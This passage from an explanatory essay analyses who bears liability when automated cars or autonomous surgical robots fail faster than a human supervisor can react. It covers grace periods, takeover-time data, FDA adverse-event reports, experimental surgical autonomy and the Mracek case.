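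In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman separates limitations from misbehaviour to decide how much a Level 2 supervisor could have done. A car that never attempts to stop at traffic lights has a limitation that a driver can learn and plan for. A sudden swerve that no ordinary driver could correct is misbehaviour, which Koopman would treat as a design defect. A car that stops at 999 stop signs and drives through the thousandth falls between the two, and Koopman thinks no supervisor would still be ready to brake at that point.

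That is persuasive as psychology but hard to apply as law, because whether a failure was surprising depends on what this driver had seen the car do. The same missed stop sign could be a known limitation to a new owner and a shock to someone who has owned the car for a year. Koopman's two questions about the monitoring system are easier for a court to answer. Did it detect that the driver was not paying enough attention? If so, did the car respond by driving more cautiously and, if necessary, stopping? If the answer to both is yes, the company has a fair claim that the driver should bear much of the loss. If the answer to either is no, the company should bear a substantial share, even though the driver had a duty to watch.

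### What each rule encourages

Legal economists often favour placing a loss on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. At Level 2, constant attention is difficult and unreliable across millions of hours of uneventful driving, while one software change can protect an entire fleet, even if the driver in a single crash may seem to have needed only to look up. After a timely request at Level 3, however, the driver has a signal showing exactly when to act, and responding takes very little effort. A rule that moves responsibility to the driver only after a fair interval fits this change better than one that holds the same side responsible for the whole journey.

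Dividing fault can weaken the company's incentive to improve safety. Suppose a better sensor costs $20 million and would prevent crashes costing $30 million. A company that pays for all the crashes gains $10 million by fitting it, but one that pays only a third, roughly Tesla's share of the compensatory damages in Florida, would spend $20 million to save $10 million. Punitive damages, recalls and lost sales can restore the incentive, but less predictably.

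The rules also differ in whether a company gains by giving up control just before a crash. It would gain a great deal under any law that based liability only on whether the automation was on at impact. If the driver is liable throughout, the company gains nothing from a late disengagement but has no reason to prevent one. The other rules remove the advantage in different ways. Under one, the legal driver stays the same when the system shuts off. Under another, a 10-second grace period still covers a crash half a second after disengagement. Under a third, a jury can consider the seconds before the crash if the lawyers have the data. On the podcast, Koopman compares a zero-second rule to letting a car hand over control a tenth of a second before it goes off a cliff, an argument that does not depend on bad intent.

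If a grace period ends the company's responsibility a set time after each handover request, the company may program the car to request help whenever the software's confidence drops slightly. Drivers would then hear frequent, mostly needless alerts and learn to ignore them. The risk of annoying customers would limit this somewhat. Regulators could also count requests per thousand kilometres, and courts could disregard requests made without good reason.

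Some drivers would become careless if the company paid, but the threat of liability has not kept supervisors attentive either. Nautilus' *Your Robot Car Should Ignore You*, by Hod Lipson and Melba Kurman, describes a 2012 trial in which Google lent early automated cars to employees for motorway commutes. The company told them to watch the road constantly and filmed them. One turned right round to look for a phone charger on the back seat. In a test-track study of 12 drivers at Virginia Tech, 58% watched some of a DVD while the car kept its lane. The researchers had supplied entertainment and encouraged people to bring their phones, so the figure does not describe ordinary driving, but it shows how easily people accept distractions when they are offered.

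Drivers also have a reason to take care under any liability rule, because they could be hurt in a crash. The greater danger is that a driver who is protected from liability for 10 seconds will spend nine of them finishing a message. A state could still punish drivers with a fine or licence points for ignoring a request to take over, without making them pay for the whole crash.

The need to pay victims quickly strongly favours insurer-first compensation. Defect claims are slow and expensive, and *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) argues that they should be a last resort after something as simple as running a red light. Treating the computer as the driver makes such a case cheaper because the court can ask whether a careful human would have stopped, without having to find the faulty line of code. But the victim must still bring a claim and prove negligence, which an insurer-first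 rule makes unnecessary.

Insurer-first payment can leave manufacturers with little reason to fix their cars. If insurers find it too expensive to pursue manufacturers, the cost stays in everyone's premiums. Abraham and Rabin's approach would avoid this by making manufacturers directly responsible for the cost.

Contracts can undo any of these rules for the people inside the car. Smith (2026) writes in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* that the Florida victims could sue Tesla only because they were not its customers and had not agreed to private arbitration. Koopman told Congress that forced arbitration also keeps safety problems out of public view. A statute that made the company responsible but let it send every owner to arbitration would protect bystanders much better than owners.

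### Would makers become insurers of reckless drivers?

Manufacturers object that such rules would make them pay for other people's recklessness. If Tesla had to pay for every driver like McGee, careful customers would cover the cost through higher prices. The rules might also put lives at risk. Marchant and Lindor (2012) argued that liability could hold back automated cars even if they reduced the number or severity of accidents.

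The computer driver is liable only for crashes in which it drove worse than a careful human would have, so part of the objection rests on a misreading. A driver who takes over and speeds is responsible for speeding. If the man in the Katy crash pressed the accelerator deliberately, he would be the driver even if the company-as-driver rule were extended to Level 2. Koopman and Widen would also let a manufacturer pay the victim and then pursue an owner who had maliciously defeated its safeguards.

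Unlike ordinary insurers, manufacturers can also see each warning a reckless user ignores and can withdraw the feature, as Tesla could have done with McGee. Making them pay for misuse they recorded and tolerated differs from making them insure the public against bad driving.

The objection still has some force at 15 seconds. If a Level 3 driver has fallen asleep against the rules and doesn't respond to a clear request to take over, making the company the sole payer shifts the cost of that misconduct to other buyers. This is a good reason to prefer a grace period to a rule that keeps the company as the driver indefinitely.

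In Stanford CIS's *Who's Responsible When a Self-Driving Car Crashes?*, Smith says he expects manufacturers to bear "a bigger slice" of what everyone hopes will be "a much smaller pie" of crash costs. Manufacturers could still pay more overall. Suppose conventional cars cause crashes costing $100 million a year, of which drivers and their insurers pay $98 million and manufacturers $2 million. If automated cars cut the total to $10 million and manufacturers pay all of it, society saves $90 million, but the manufacturers' bill rises fivefold. They can recover the extra $8 million through higher prices, because their customers have saved $98 million, but only if buyers notice the lower premiums and accept a more expensive car.

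Widen and Koopman argue that a good overall record should not excuse an individual crash. A person with a million clean miles who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian is still responsible, and they see no reason to treat a computer differently. If automated cars have a tenth as many crashes, the company will pay far less for insurance.

The harm a strict rule could do also depends on which technology it might slow down. In his 2023 testimony, Koopman said that the documented safety gains from driver assistance came from features such as automatic emergency braking, and that automated steering was a convenience. If that is still true, slower sales of automated steering would cause few additional deaths. The argument does not apply to fully driverless cars, which could prevent crashes by replacing drunk and distracted drivers.

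Clear rules may encourage adoption even when they are strict. According to Koopman, Mercedes-Benz launched its Level 3 system in Europe before America because of the certainty of getting approval in advance. Buyers also have little reason to pay for a car that lets them read while it drives if a prosecutor may later treat the reading as a crime.

### How long should a fixed period be?

Widen and Koopman take their 10 seconds from UN Regulation No. 157. The number is a reasonable start, but the regulation sets how long a car must wait for its driver to take over, not when the driver is to blame.

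One way to test a period is to ask how many drivers could not have avoided a crash just as it ended. The table uses the same assumed takeover times as before, with a car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 7 m/s².

| Grace period | Latest moment to start braking | Drivers too slow to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 2.9 s | 45% |
| 7 s | 4.9 s | 10% |
| 10 s | 7.9 s | 1% |
| 15 s | 12.9 s | 0.05% |

A 5-second period would expose almost half of these drivers to blame for a crash they could not have prevented. Extending the period from 7 to 10 seconds would protect another 9 drivers in every 100, while extending it from 10 to 15 would protect only about 1 more in every 100. On these assumptions, 10 seconds is a sensible minimum, and there are probably more very slow drivers than the assumptions imply.

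The braking column also shows a problem with switching responsibility at exactly 10 seconds. A driver who takes over after 9 seconds and hits the van at 10.5 has acted within the grace period but has had only 1.5 seconds to brake. That driver would be held responsible for a crash that was already unavoidable. The law should protect drivers who take over in time until the necessary manoeuvre is complete, provided they drive competently.

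Even 10 seconds will sometimes be too short. JURIST raises the possibility that a car has already put its driver in an unrecoverable position by the time it issues a takeover request. Koopman writes that people can need tens of seconds to respond to complicated situations. On the podcast, he says the time must depend on what drivers are allowed to do, so a company that lets them watch films must account for how long they take to stop watching. A regulator could therefore set 10 seconds as a minimum and require more for absorbing activities.

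Letting the car calculate a separate period for each driver would be more accurate but harder to defend in court. The company's software would then determine how long the company remained liable. If lawmakers want periods that vary, a regulator should approve the formula beforehand, and the car should show the driver a countdown.

Any fixed time limit treats some nearly identical crashes differently. Under a ten-second limit, the company is liable for a crash at 9.9 seconds, while the driver may be liable for one at 10.1. Alcohol limits have the same defect, and lawmakers accept it because people can know the rule in advance. The cutoff is less harsh if, after it passes, a court can consider the driver's fault without automatically holding the driver responsible for everything.

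### Does Level 4 remove the problem?

Google chose the most direct solution, which was to eliminate the handover. Lipson and Kurman report that, after watching its employees stop supervising, the company announced in October 2015 that it would pursue only cars that needed no human intervention. Lipson and Kurman agreed with the decision, arguing that splitting a critical task between two parties encourages each to assume that the other will act.

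A Level 4 car removes the urgent handover to the person inside. A car that works only on certain roads still hands over control sometimes, but avoiding a crash no longer depends on the person taking over. The car can still cause trouble by stopping, for example in front of a fire engine on its way to a call.

Many driverless cars also rely on people elsewhere. Smith's slides describe a car that reaches a crash site and waits in its lane until someone at a monitoring centre sketches a path around the crash. The car then follows the path using its own sensors. The remote worker is under little time pressure because the car has already stopped. The weak point is how many requests remote staff can handle at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis requested help at so many dead traffic signals that remote staff could not keep up, and the waiting cars contributed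 to gridlock. Smith notes that a federal advisory committee had warned of this kind of failure a year earlier. In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026), he adds that local officials want to know what companies will do if a disaster cuts off communications entirely.

Remote supervision is riskier. A person at a screen who must notice danger and intervene while the car is moving faces all the problems of Level 2, plus a connection delay. Koopman warns in *Truths and Myths about Automated Vehicle Safety* that remote monitoring brings back automation complacency. He has also described a supervisor watching ten cars at once. Someone who looked at each car for one second in turn would leave every car unwatched for nine seconds. A hazard visible for eight seconds, as in the emergency-scene crashes, could appear and end in a collision before the supervisor looked at that car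 again.

This concern has already come up in a lawsuit. *Fired Tesla Manager Says Full Self-Driving Cars Were 'Rolling Hazards'* (Campbell, 2026) reports that a former manager accuses Tesla of overextending the safety operators who oversee its robotaxis. No court has yet tested the claims.

Koopman also sees a legal loophole. Many American states regulate only Level 3 and above, so a company might avoid those rules by calling its robotaxi Level 2 and arguing that a remote worker supervises it. He would regulate any car without a driver or controls inside as a robotaxi, whatever its maker calls it.

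Victims should find it easier to get compensation from a remote operator's employer than from a private driver, because employers normally pay for their workers' negligence on the job. Criminal blame is less certain. The Uniform Law Commission excludes remote driving from its model law, but accepts in its commentary that a remote driver employed by the company could end automated operation by taking over. That employee might then become the legal driver of a car already heading for a collision. Arizona similarly prosecuted only Rafaela Vasquez after the Tempe crash. Smith more recently avoids this result by treating the company as the driver whether it acts through software or staff.

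## Does the same problem arise with surgical robots?

A late handover cannot happen with most surgical robots now in use, because the surgeon never gives up control. It can happen with the few machines that cut bone or soft tissue by themselves, and with the more capable robots that researchers are testing on animals. A surgeon can usually halt a robot much faster than a driver can stop a car. But halting the robot does not close an artery it has already cut, and the team may need a minute or more to reach the bleeding by hand.

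### Six levels of surgical autonomy

Cars had an official scale of automation before medical robots did. In *Medical robotics* (2017), Yang, Cambias and colleagues proposed a six-level scale for medicine.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies the surgeon's movements | Controls every movement | The da Vinci |
| 1 | Guides or limits the movement | Keeps continuous control | A robot that holds a tool within set boundaries |
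| 2 | Performs a task by itself | Starts the task, watches and steps in if needed | The AquaBeam |
| 3 | Generates a strategy and carries it out | Chooses or approves the strategy | The TSolution One |
| 4 | Makes medical decisions | Supervises, as a senior surgeon supervises a trainee | None in hospitals |
| 5 | Performs whole operations | Nothing | None |

The da Vinci is by far the most common surgical robot. The surgeon sits at a console, watches a magnified image from a camera inside the patient, and moves two hand controls. The robot's arms repeat those movements on a smaller scale, using instruments inserted through small cuts in the skin. If the surgeon's hands stop, the instruments should stop. The robot can break down, but it doesn't operate on its own, so it has no task to hand back to the surgeon.

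The AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a jet of water. The surgeon uses a camera and ultrasound to map the tissue for removal, and the robot then moves the jet according to that map. The TSolution One prepares bone for a hip or knee implant. Its software designs a plan for the patient's anatomy, and the robot mills the bone while the surgeon watches the cutting tool and a monitor.

Unlike a car's automation level, a surgical robot's level does not indicate how closely a person must watch. Yang and colleagues wrote that a Level 3 surgical robot can work "without close oversight", yet the surgeon using a TSolution One watches throughout, much like the driver of a Level 2 car. Writers also apply the scale differently. The 2026 article *Surgery 4.0* puts robotic bone milling at Level 4, along with laser eye surgery, in which the laser follows a programmed sequence after the surgeon sets it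 up.

### What American regulators have cleared

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) made the most thorough count, in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*. They screened 37,981 records from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and identified 49 surgical robots. Their version of the scale starts at Level 1, so they put the da Vinci there instead of at Level 0.

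| Level | Robots | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 86% | The da Vinci |
| 2 | 4 | 8% | The AquaBeam; a handheld knee-surgery tool that corrects for the surgeon's hand movements |
| 3 | 3 | 6% | The TSolution One; robots for prostate biopsies and hair transplants |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0% | |

The count treats every model equally, so it understates how rare autonomy is in practice. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites about 3.15 million da Vinci operations worldwide in 2025.

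All the Level 2 and 3 robots in the review require the surgeon to choose which automated actions the robot carries out. That gives the surgeon time to think before the cutting starts, but no extra time to intervene if the cutting goes wrong. The FDA had clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 robots, although these included all three at Level 3 and three of the four at Level 2.

More recent clearances do not appear to have gone beyond Level 3. BioWorld reported in December 2025 that the FDA had cleared Medtronic's Hugo robot, which a surgeon operates from a console, as with the da Vinci. In March 2025 the agency cleared mBôs, a knee-replacement robot, according to MedTech Dive. Its arm has a built-in saw, and the FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics describes it as a device to assist surgeons. Robots that operate on soft tissue by themselves are still mostly experimental. *Occupancy Network-Guided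 Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), a paper on removing kidney tumours, identifies only three earlier studies in which a robot autonomously cut out a tumour-like mass.

### Eight gallbladders without a surgeon's hands

American surgeons remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year. In each operation, they clip and then cut the duct and the artery that lead to the organ. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) automated this part of the operation on pig organs outside the body. Their system completed it on all eight test gallbladders, none of which were used in training, and no surgeon had to intervene.

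SRT-H uses two programs, instead of a surgeon's hands, to control a da Vinci robot. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the experiment, a planner processes the five latest camera images every three seconds and issues an instruction in plain English, such as "grab gallbladder". A second program combines the instruction with images from three cameras and generates about two seconds of arm movement. The robot repeats this cycle through 17 steps.

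The researchers trained both programs on about 17 hours of recordings in which people operated the robot on 34 other pig organs. To teach the system to recover from mistakes, the operators sometimes deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers and then corrected the error, according to the team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025).

The planner also decides whether the robot needs to correct itself and, if so, replaces the task instruction with a corrective one, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". In one test, the clip applier approached both tubes at once, and the planner redirected it to a single tube. In others, the planner corrected the robot after it missed a grasp or the clip applier overshot its target.

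The planner correctly identified the next step 97% of the time and the need for a correction 95% of the time, but chose the right correction only 70% of the time. The operations probably succeeded anyway because the planner could try again three seconds later. Retrying works for a missed grasp but would not work for a cut through the wrong duct. The project page limits the aim to recovering from "small, non-critical mistakes".

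People still loaded clips and changed tools, as a surgical nurse would, while the robot paused. They could also steer it by voice, and The Robot Report gives the example "move the left arm a bit to the left". Saying this takes about three seconds, as long as a whole planning cycle, so voice control suits guidance better than emergencies.

Eight successes in a row do not show that the system is safe. A robot that failed in 31% of operations would still have about a 5% chance of completing eight without a failure. Unlike a living patient's organs, the ones in these operations did not bleed or move with breathing. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but was about 41% slower. The slower pace may help anyone supervising the robot, because it leaves more time to notice a mistake.

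### Operations on live animals in 2026

Yee and colleagues let a robot burn through living tissue. They attached sensors to ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded surgeons making 849 attempts to remove the appendix in four live rabbits. They trained their software on those recordings and tested it on four other rabbits.

| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot completed the operation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
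| Time under automatic control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | None |
| Time burning tissue | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | None |

In each operation, the surgeon placed the instruments, handed control to the software and could take it back at any moment. The surgeon also pressed a key to mark each new phase, because the robot's own estimate of the phase matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time.

The fourth operation failed at the handover from the surgeon to the robot. The left arm started in an awkward position, and a safety limit stopped it before the software could move anything. The surgical team finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

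Yee and colleagues did not measure how quickly the surgeon could have taken back control. Their four operations, one per animal, were too few to show how often the surgeon would need to take over.

*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes another experiment, with less autonomy. Human-shaped robots removed the gallbladders of two live pigs while a surgeon at a console controlled the instruments. When the team needed to place clips by hand, it withdrew one robotic arm and left the rest of the robot in position, so a handover does not always require removing the whole machine.

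### Noticing an error and stopping the robot

A surgeon who supervises an autonomous robot has to notice errors on a screen. The camera shows only part of the abdomen, so damage behind an organ or outside the picture may go unseen until blood appears. Errors in a plan can be even harder to spot. If the surgeon has approved a map that marks healthy tissue for removal, the robot will move as expected while it removes too much.

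Once the surgeon notices, the time left depends on how far the tool is from anything vital. Suppose a tool is moving at speed *v* towards an artery at distance *d*. If the arm takes a time *τ* to respond to a stop command, the surgeon's takeover time *t* must satisfy

*t* ≤ *d*/*v* − *τ*.

Yee and colleagues measured a delay of 85 milliseconds before their robot arm began responding to commands, followed by a gradual response with a time constant of 205 milliseconds. These add up to *τ* ≈ 0.29 seconds, though an emergency brake might act faster. They also capped instrument speed at 50 millimetres per second. The table compares that limit with an assumed speed of 5 millimetres per second for careful cutting.

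| Distance to the artery | Time to react at 5 mm/s | Time to react at 50 mm/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 0.1 s | None |
| 10 mm | 1.7 s | None |
| 20 mm | 3.7 s | 0.1 s |
| 50 mm | 9.7 s | 0.7 s |

A car on a motorway travels at about 600 times the robot's speed limit, but its driver has tens or hundreds of metres in which to react, while a surgeon may have only a few millimetres. Even at the robot's slower speed, nobody could react in time to protect an artery 2 millimetres away, since the fastest group in the driving experiments needed 0.69 seconds on average.

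In two of the rabbit operations, the robot burned tissue for about three seconds in total. If it had started burning in the wrong place and the surgeon had needed three seconds to intervene, the damage would already have been complete.

Automatic safeguards can act sooner than a person. In the rabbit experiments, the current could flow only if the software requested it twice in a row with sufficient confidence, the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed, the system was armed, and an operator's safety switch allowed it. These checks can prevent an accidental burn in empty space, but they don't verify that the closed jaws are holding the right tissue.

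Surgical robots can also stop in different ways. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) explains that a da Vinci enters a safety state when it detects a fault it cannot resolve. If the fault is recoverable, the team can reset the system and continue; otherwise, it has to finish the operation without the robot. In either case, the surgeon temporarily loses the use of the instruments, which may be the only means of controlling a bleed.

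### How quickly can surgeons take over?

Surgery does not appear to have an equivalent of the large pooled studies of drivers' takeover times, partly because most hospital robots have no autonomous mode to take over from. The closest evidence comes from emergency drills, which measure how long a team needs to respond and remove the robot.

Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026), in *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, staged a cardiac arrest without warning the six teams. The teams took 18.5 seconds on average to begin removing the robot. After two debriefings and a gap of three to five months, they took 7.2 seconds in another unannounced drill. Both times are well above the two to three seconds typical of an urgent takeover in a car. But a driver only has to steer or brake, while the members of an operating team have to recognise the emergency, tell one another and agree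 on what to do.

The drills cannot show how long a surgeon would need to correct a robot's wrong movement. That could take less time than organising a team, especially if the surgeon's hands were already on the controls, or longer if the surgeon had not noticed the mistake.

The short periods of automatic control in current experiments should also help supervisors stay attentive. In the laboratory studies that Bainbridge cites, people's attention failed after about half an hour, whereas the longest automatic period in the rabbit experiments lasted 34 seconds. Future robots may perform whole operations and seldom fail, which would recreate the conditions that make supervisors inattentive. Yang and colleagues warn that surgeons' dexterity and basic skills may decline as robots do more of the work, so the person taking over could be out of practice.

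### Removing the robot and opening the patient

If the surgeon cannot fix a problem through the robot, the team may have to convert to open surgery. To do this, the team releases the instruments from the tissue, withdraws them, detaches the robot's arms from the tubes through which the instruments enter the body, and rolls the machine away. *Standardising robotic system setup* notes that staff cannot drive the robot's cart away while any arm is still attached. If an instrument has jammed shut, someone has to open it with a hexagonal key.

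In *Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery*, Ballas, Cesta and colleagues (2019) timed how quickly 21 gynaecologists and trainees responded to a simulated emergency. While each participant operated a da Vinci robot on a dummy, a major blood vessel began to spurt red fluid. Before training, participants took an average of 139 seconds from recognising the emergency to opening the abdomen. Four weeks after a training session, they took an average of 89 seconds.

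Other teams have also become much faster with practice. The table includes earlier drills by Patki and Huser, as summarised by Hübler and colleagues. It also includes one by Shah, taken from *When seconds matter*, a review of robotic emergencies by Büdeyri, Ramspott and colleagues (2026).

| Drill | What the researchers timed | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballas | Recognising a major bleed to opening the abdomen | 139 s | 89 s |
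| Hübler | Cardiac arrest to first chest compression | 58 s | 32 s |
| Patki | Removing the robot | 86 s | 25 s |
| Huser | Removing the robot | About 110 s | 40 s |
| Shah | Removing the robot | 3 min | 40 s |

Removing the robot would probably take longer in a real operating room than these times suggest. Ballas and colleagues' participants knew that the course emphasised speed, and timing started only after they had recognised the emergency. In Hübler and colleagues' drills, staff removed a da Vinci in 21 seconds on average and a Hugo in 41. The same staff had needed 4.0 and 5.6 minutes, respectively, for routine removals from real patients. The drills were faster partly because staff were treating the removal as urgent and partly because there was no living patient.

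Rushing can also cause mistakes. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes 20 simulated conversions during prostate removal, in which practice reduced conversion time by 55.2%. The slower conversions also had more errors, and 70% of the errors came from doing tasks out of order.

### Why halting is not enough

A car that has stopped on the hard shoulder is usually safer than one still moving without a competent driver. A robot that stops over healthy tissue may be just as safe, and the surgeon can take several minutes to decide what to do next. But if the robot has cut an artery, the patient keeps losing blood. At half a litre a minute, for example, the patient would lose almost 1.2 litres in the 139 seconds that Ballas and colleagues' participants needed before training, and about 0.7 litres in the 89 seconds they needed afterwards.

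Removing the robot can make the bleeding worse if one of its instruments is holding the vessel shut. For *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026) asked surgeons, assistants and other specialists from ten countries to agree on what to do. In the final round, all 40 respondents said the arm controlling the bleeding should stay in place until the team has another way to control it. If the team cannot control the bleeding at all, it should remove the instruments immediately, and a trained assistant may open the abdomen before the surgeon has left the console and scrubbed in.

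The panel agreed less about when the surgeon should stop operating. Seven of the 41 who answered rejected the rule that the surgeon should stop as soon as the team decides to remove the robot, even if the bleeding is not under control. Their objection is understandable, because the surgeon at the console may be the only person who can reach the bleeding vessel at that moment.

These recommendations are expert opinion and do not prove that the agreed steps save lives, but 35 of the 52 experts on the panel had been through at least one emergency removal. Only 28 worked in units with a formal procedure for it. Such emergencies are uncommon. Surgeons convert to another technique in about 1% of robotic operations.

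### What failure reports show

Alemzadeh and colleagues give the broadest picture of what goes wrong during robotic operations. They analysed 10,624 reports that the FDA received between 2000 and 2013, when surgeons in the United States performed more than 1.7 million robotic operations. The reports included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. The table shows the main types of malfunction. "Conversion" means that the team finished the operation without the robot.

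| Malfunction | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Led to conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnt or broken pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 2.4% |
| Sparks or damaged covers on instrument tips | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 1.6% |
| Instruments moved unintentionally or did not work | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 8.6% |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | 61.6% |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 | 0 | 52.7% |

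Of the problems in these data, the unintended movements are most like a car suddenly swerving. Some instruments moved without a command from the surgeon or would not stop. But the same category includes instruments that failed to work or that the system did not recognise, so there were fewer than 1,078 dangerous movements. System errors and video failures caused fewer reported injuries, but most of these faults forced the team to finish the operation without the robot.

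In one reported heart or chest operation, an electronic component failed and caused a non-recoverable error. The surgeon chose to continue, holding the camera by hand, instead of converting to another surgical method. The operation became very long, the gas that kept the working space open escaped, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues also point to inadequate training for such faults, so blaming only the robot or only the surgeon would leave out part of the cause.

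Most of the reported deaths cannot be clearly attributed to the robot. Reporters attributed half of the 86 deaths reported up to 2012 to the inherent risks of surgery and 7% to mistakes by surgeons or staff. They gave no cause for almost a third. Device malfunctions played a larger role in injuries, appearing in 62% of the 410 injury reports from the same years.

The figures do not reliably measure how often robots fail. Manufacturers and distributors submitted about 98% of the reports, and many incidents never reach the FDA. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 0.46 reported malfunctions per 100 operations, whereas studies by individual hospitals found an average of 3 per 100. The number of reports rose sharply around 2013, after the manufacturer changed its reporting practices and press coverage increased, so the rise does not show that the robots became less safe.

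Later studies of the FDA's reports cover narrower groups of devices. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, identified 546 problems in robotic hip replacements between 2017 and 2021, of which 55.7% were hardware failures during surgery. In *Robotic stapler use* (2021), Giffen, Ezzone and Ekwenna linked 31 complications since 2014 to robotic staplers, counting only those serious enough to need treatment such as drugs or a transfusion.

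Nearly all the robots in Alemzadeh and colleagues' data copied a surgeon's movements, so the reports are of little use for predicting how autonomous machines will fail. They also rarely contain enough detail to reconstruct the order of events. The NTSB could establish to within a tenth of a second when Uber's car detected Elaine Herzberg, but a typical FDA report is a short written account, often by the manufacturer, that does not show how long the surgeon had to react.

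## Who is liable when a surgical robot errs faster than the surgeon can react?

If a watching surgeon had no time to stop the robot, failing to stop it was probably not negligent. The patient's best claim is usually against the manufacturer, though that is also hard to prove. Courts do not appear to have decided such a case, because nearly all the robots in hospitals still copy a surgeon's hand movements. The answer therefore depends on general rules and cases about other kinds of failure.

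### A cut after half a second

Suppose a robot is cutting tissue by itself at 5 millimetres per second, following a plan the surgeon approved. The surgeon is watching the screen with a hand on the stop control, as the manufacturer instructs. The tool leaves its planned path and half a second later cuts an artery 2.5 millimetres away.

The robot arm in the rabbit experiments took about 0.29 seconds to respond to a command. With a similar arm, the surgeon would have had to notice the error and press the control within 0.21 seconds, far less than the fastest group of drivers needed in the takeover experiments.

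A different design could have prevented the cut. After a stop command, this arm would travel about 1.45 millimetres further (5 × 0.29). If the robot had stopped automatically when it strayed 1 millimetre from its path, it would have halted just short of the artery. If it had slowed to 1 millimetre per second near blood vessels, the surgeon would have had about 2.2 seconds to react.

### The claim against the surgeon

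Medical malpractice is negligence by a professional. A patient must show that the surgeon's care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent specialist in similar circumstances, and that this caused the harm. Another surgeon usually has to testify about that standard. No competent surgeon could have reacted in 0.21 seconds, so the claim fails if it concerns only the half-second before the cut.

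The patient's lawyer would therefore look at what the surgeon did earlier. Planning to bring the tool within 2.5 millimetres of an artery may itself have been careless. In *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, a white paper for a society of surgeons, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2025) describe the operating surgeon as the final decision-maker. In their view, a surgeon who follows a flawed software recommendation is negligent if a prudent colleague would have recognised the flaw.

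The lawyer would also look at what happened after the cut. In the emergency drills described earlier, teams that had not practised took much longer to reach a major bleed. Even if the surgeon is not liable for the cut, they could be liable for harm from blood lost because of such a delay.

### The claim against the hospital

A hospital is normally liable for the negligence of surgeons it employs. But many American surgeons are independent contractors, so their patients often have to show that the hospital itself was negligent, for example by letting an unprepared surgeon use the robot. MDedge, a medical news site, discusses such a claim and warns that causation may be the hardest part to prove.

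An inquest in England showed that a hospital may require little preparation from its surgeons. Stephen Pettitt died in 2015 after robot-assisted heart surgery, the first operation of its kind in the United Kingdom. According to Counsel, a magazine for barristers, the lead surgeon had received no one-to-one training and had practised only on a simulator. The coroner found no guidelines on training for the procedure. An inquest does not decide who must pay, and according to Counsel there were no known reported civil cases on robotic surgery in England.

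In the half-second example, better training would not have prevented the cut, though it might have limited the bleeding. A missed software update could matter more. Hashimoto and colleagues write that a hospital may breach its duty to provide safe equipment if it fails to install necessary updates or keeps using a system that performs poorly. If an available update would have kept the tool on its path, the patient would have a strong claim against the hospital.

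Injured patients usually cannot hold an American hospital strictly liable for a defective product, because courts generally treat hospitals as providers of a service, not as sellers of the devices their surgeons use.

### Proving that the robot was defective

The manufacturer is the natural defendant, since its machine strayed from the path. The patient must show that the robot was defective when it left the manufacturer and that the defect caused the injury. An engineer could testify that an automatic stop at 1 millimetre was feasible and would have saved the artery. The manufacturer might reply that such a narrow limit would make the robot halt constantly, which would prolong the operation and add new risks. Carmakers make a similar argument about unnecessary braking.

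A patient who cannot identify the defect can sometimes rely on the malfunction theory, which lets a jury infer a defect from circumstantial evidence. Under Pennsylvania law, the patient must show that the product malfunctioned and must rule out abnormal use and other reasonable causes.

Roland Mracek sued Intuitive Surgical, the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot, after a prostate operation in 2005. During the operation, the robot displayed error messages and stopped working. Beglinger (2019) recounts that the team repeatedly tried to reposition the arms, detach the robot and restart it. A company representative could not fix it either, and the surgeon finished with ordinary keyhole instruments. Mracek later had heavy bleeding, lasting groin pain and erectile dysfunction.

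Mracek submitted no expert report. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, the trial judge, Kelly (2009), recorded Intuitive's argument that he could not succeed on any of his claims without an expert report criticising the robot. Kelly ruled for Intuitive on all the claims. Mracek appealed on the malfunction claim, arguing that his own doctors could testify and that a jury could easily understand a robot that displayed errors and stopped.

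The appeal court ruled against Mracek without deciding whether he needed an expert report. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, Judge Barry (2010) wrote that nothing in the evidence would let a jury infer that the malfunction had caused his injuries. The surgeon's report described the malfunction but gave no cause for it, and Mracek's urologist had not said what caused the erectile dysfunction. The gap was serious because erectile dysfunction is a common complication of prostate surgery even when the equipment works.

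The patient in the half-second example has better evidence of causation, because the video should show the tool cutting the artery. But the patient must still rule out a bad plan, poor maintenance and movement of the patient's body. That requires an engineer with access to the robot's records, and the manufacturer may be the only party able to interpret them.

### Warnings, and what Taylor decided

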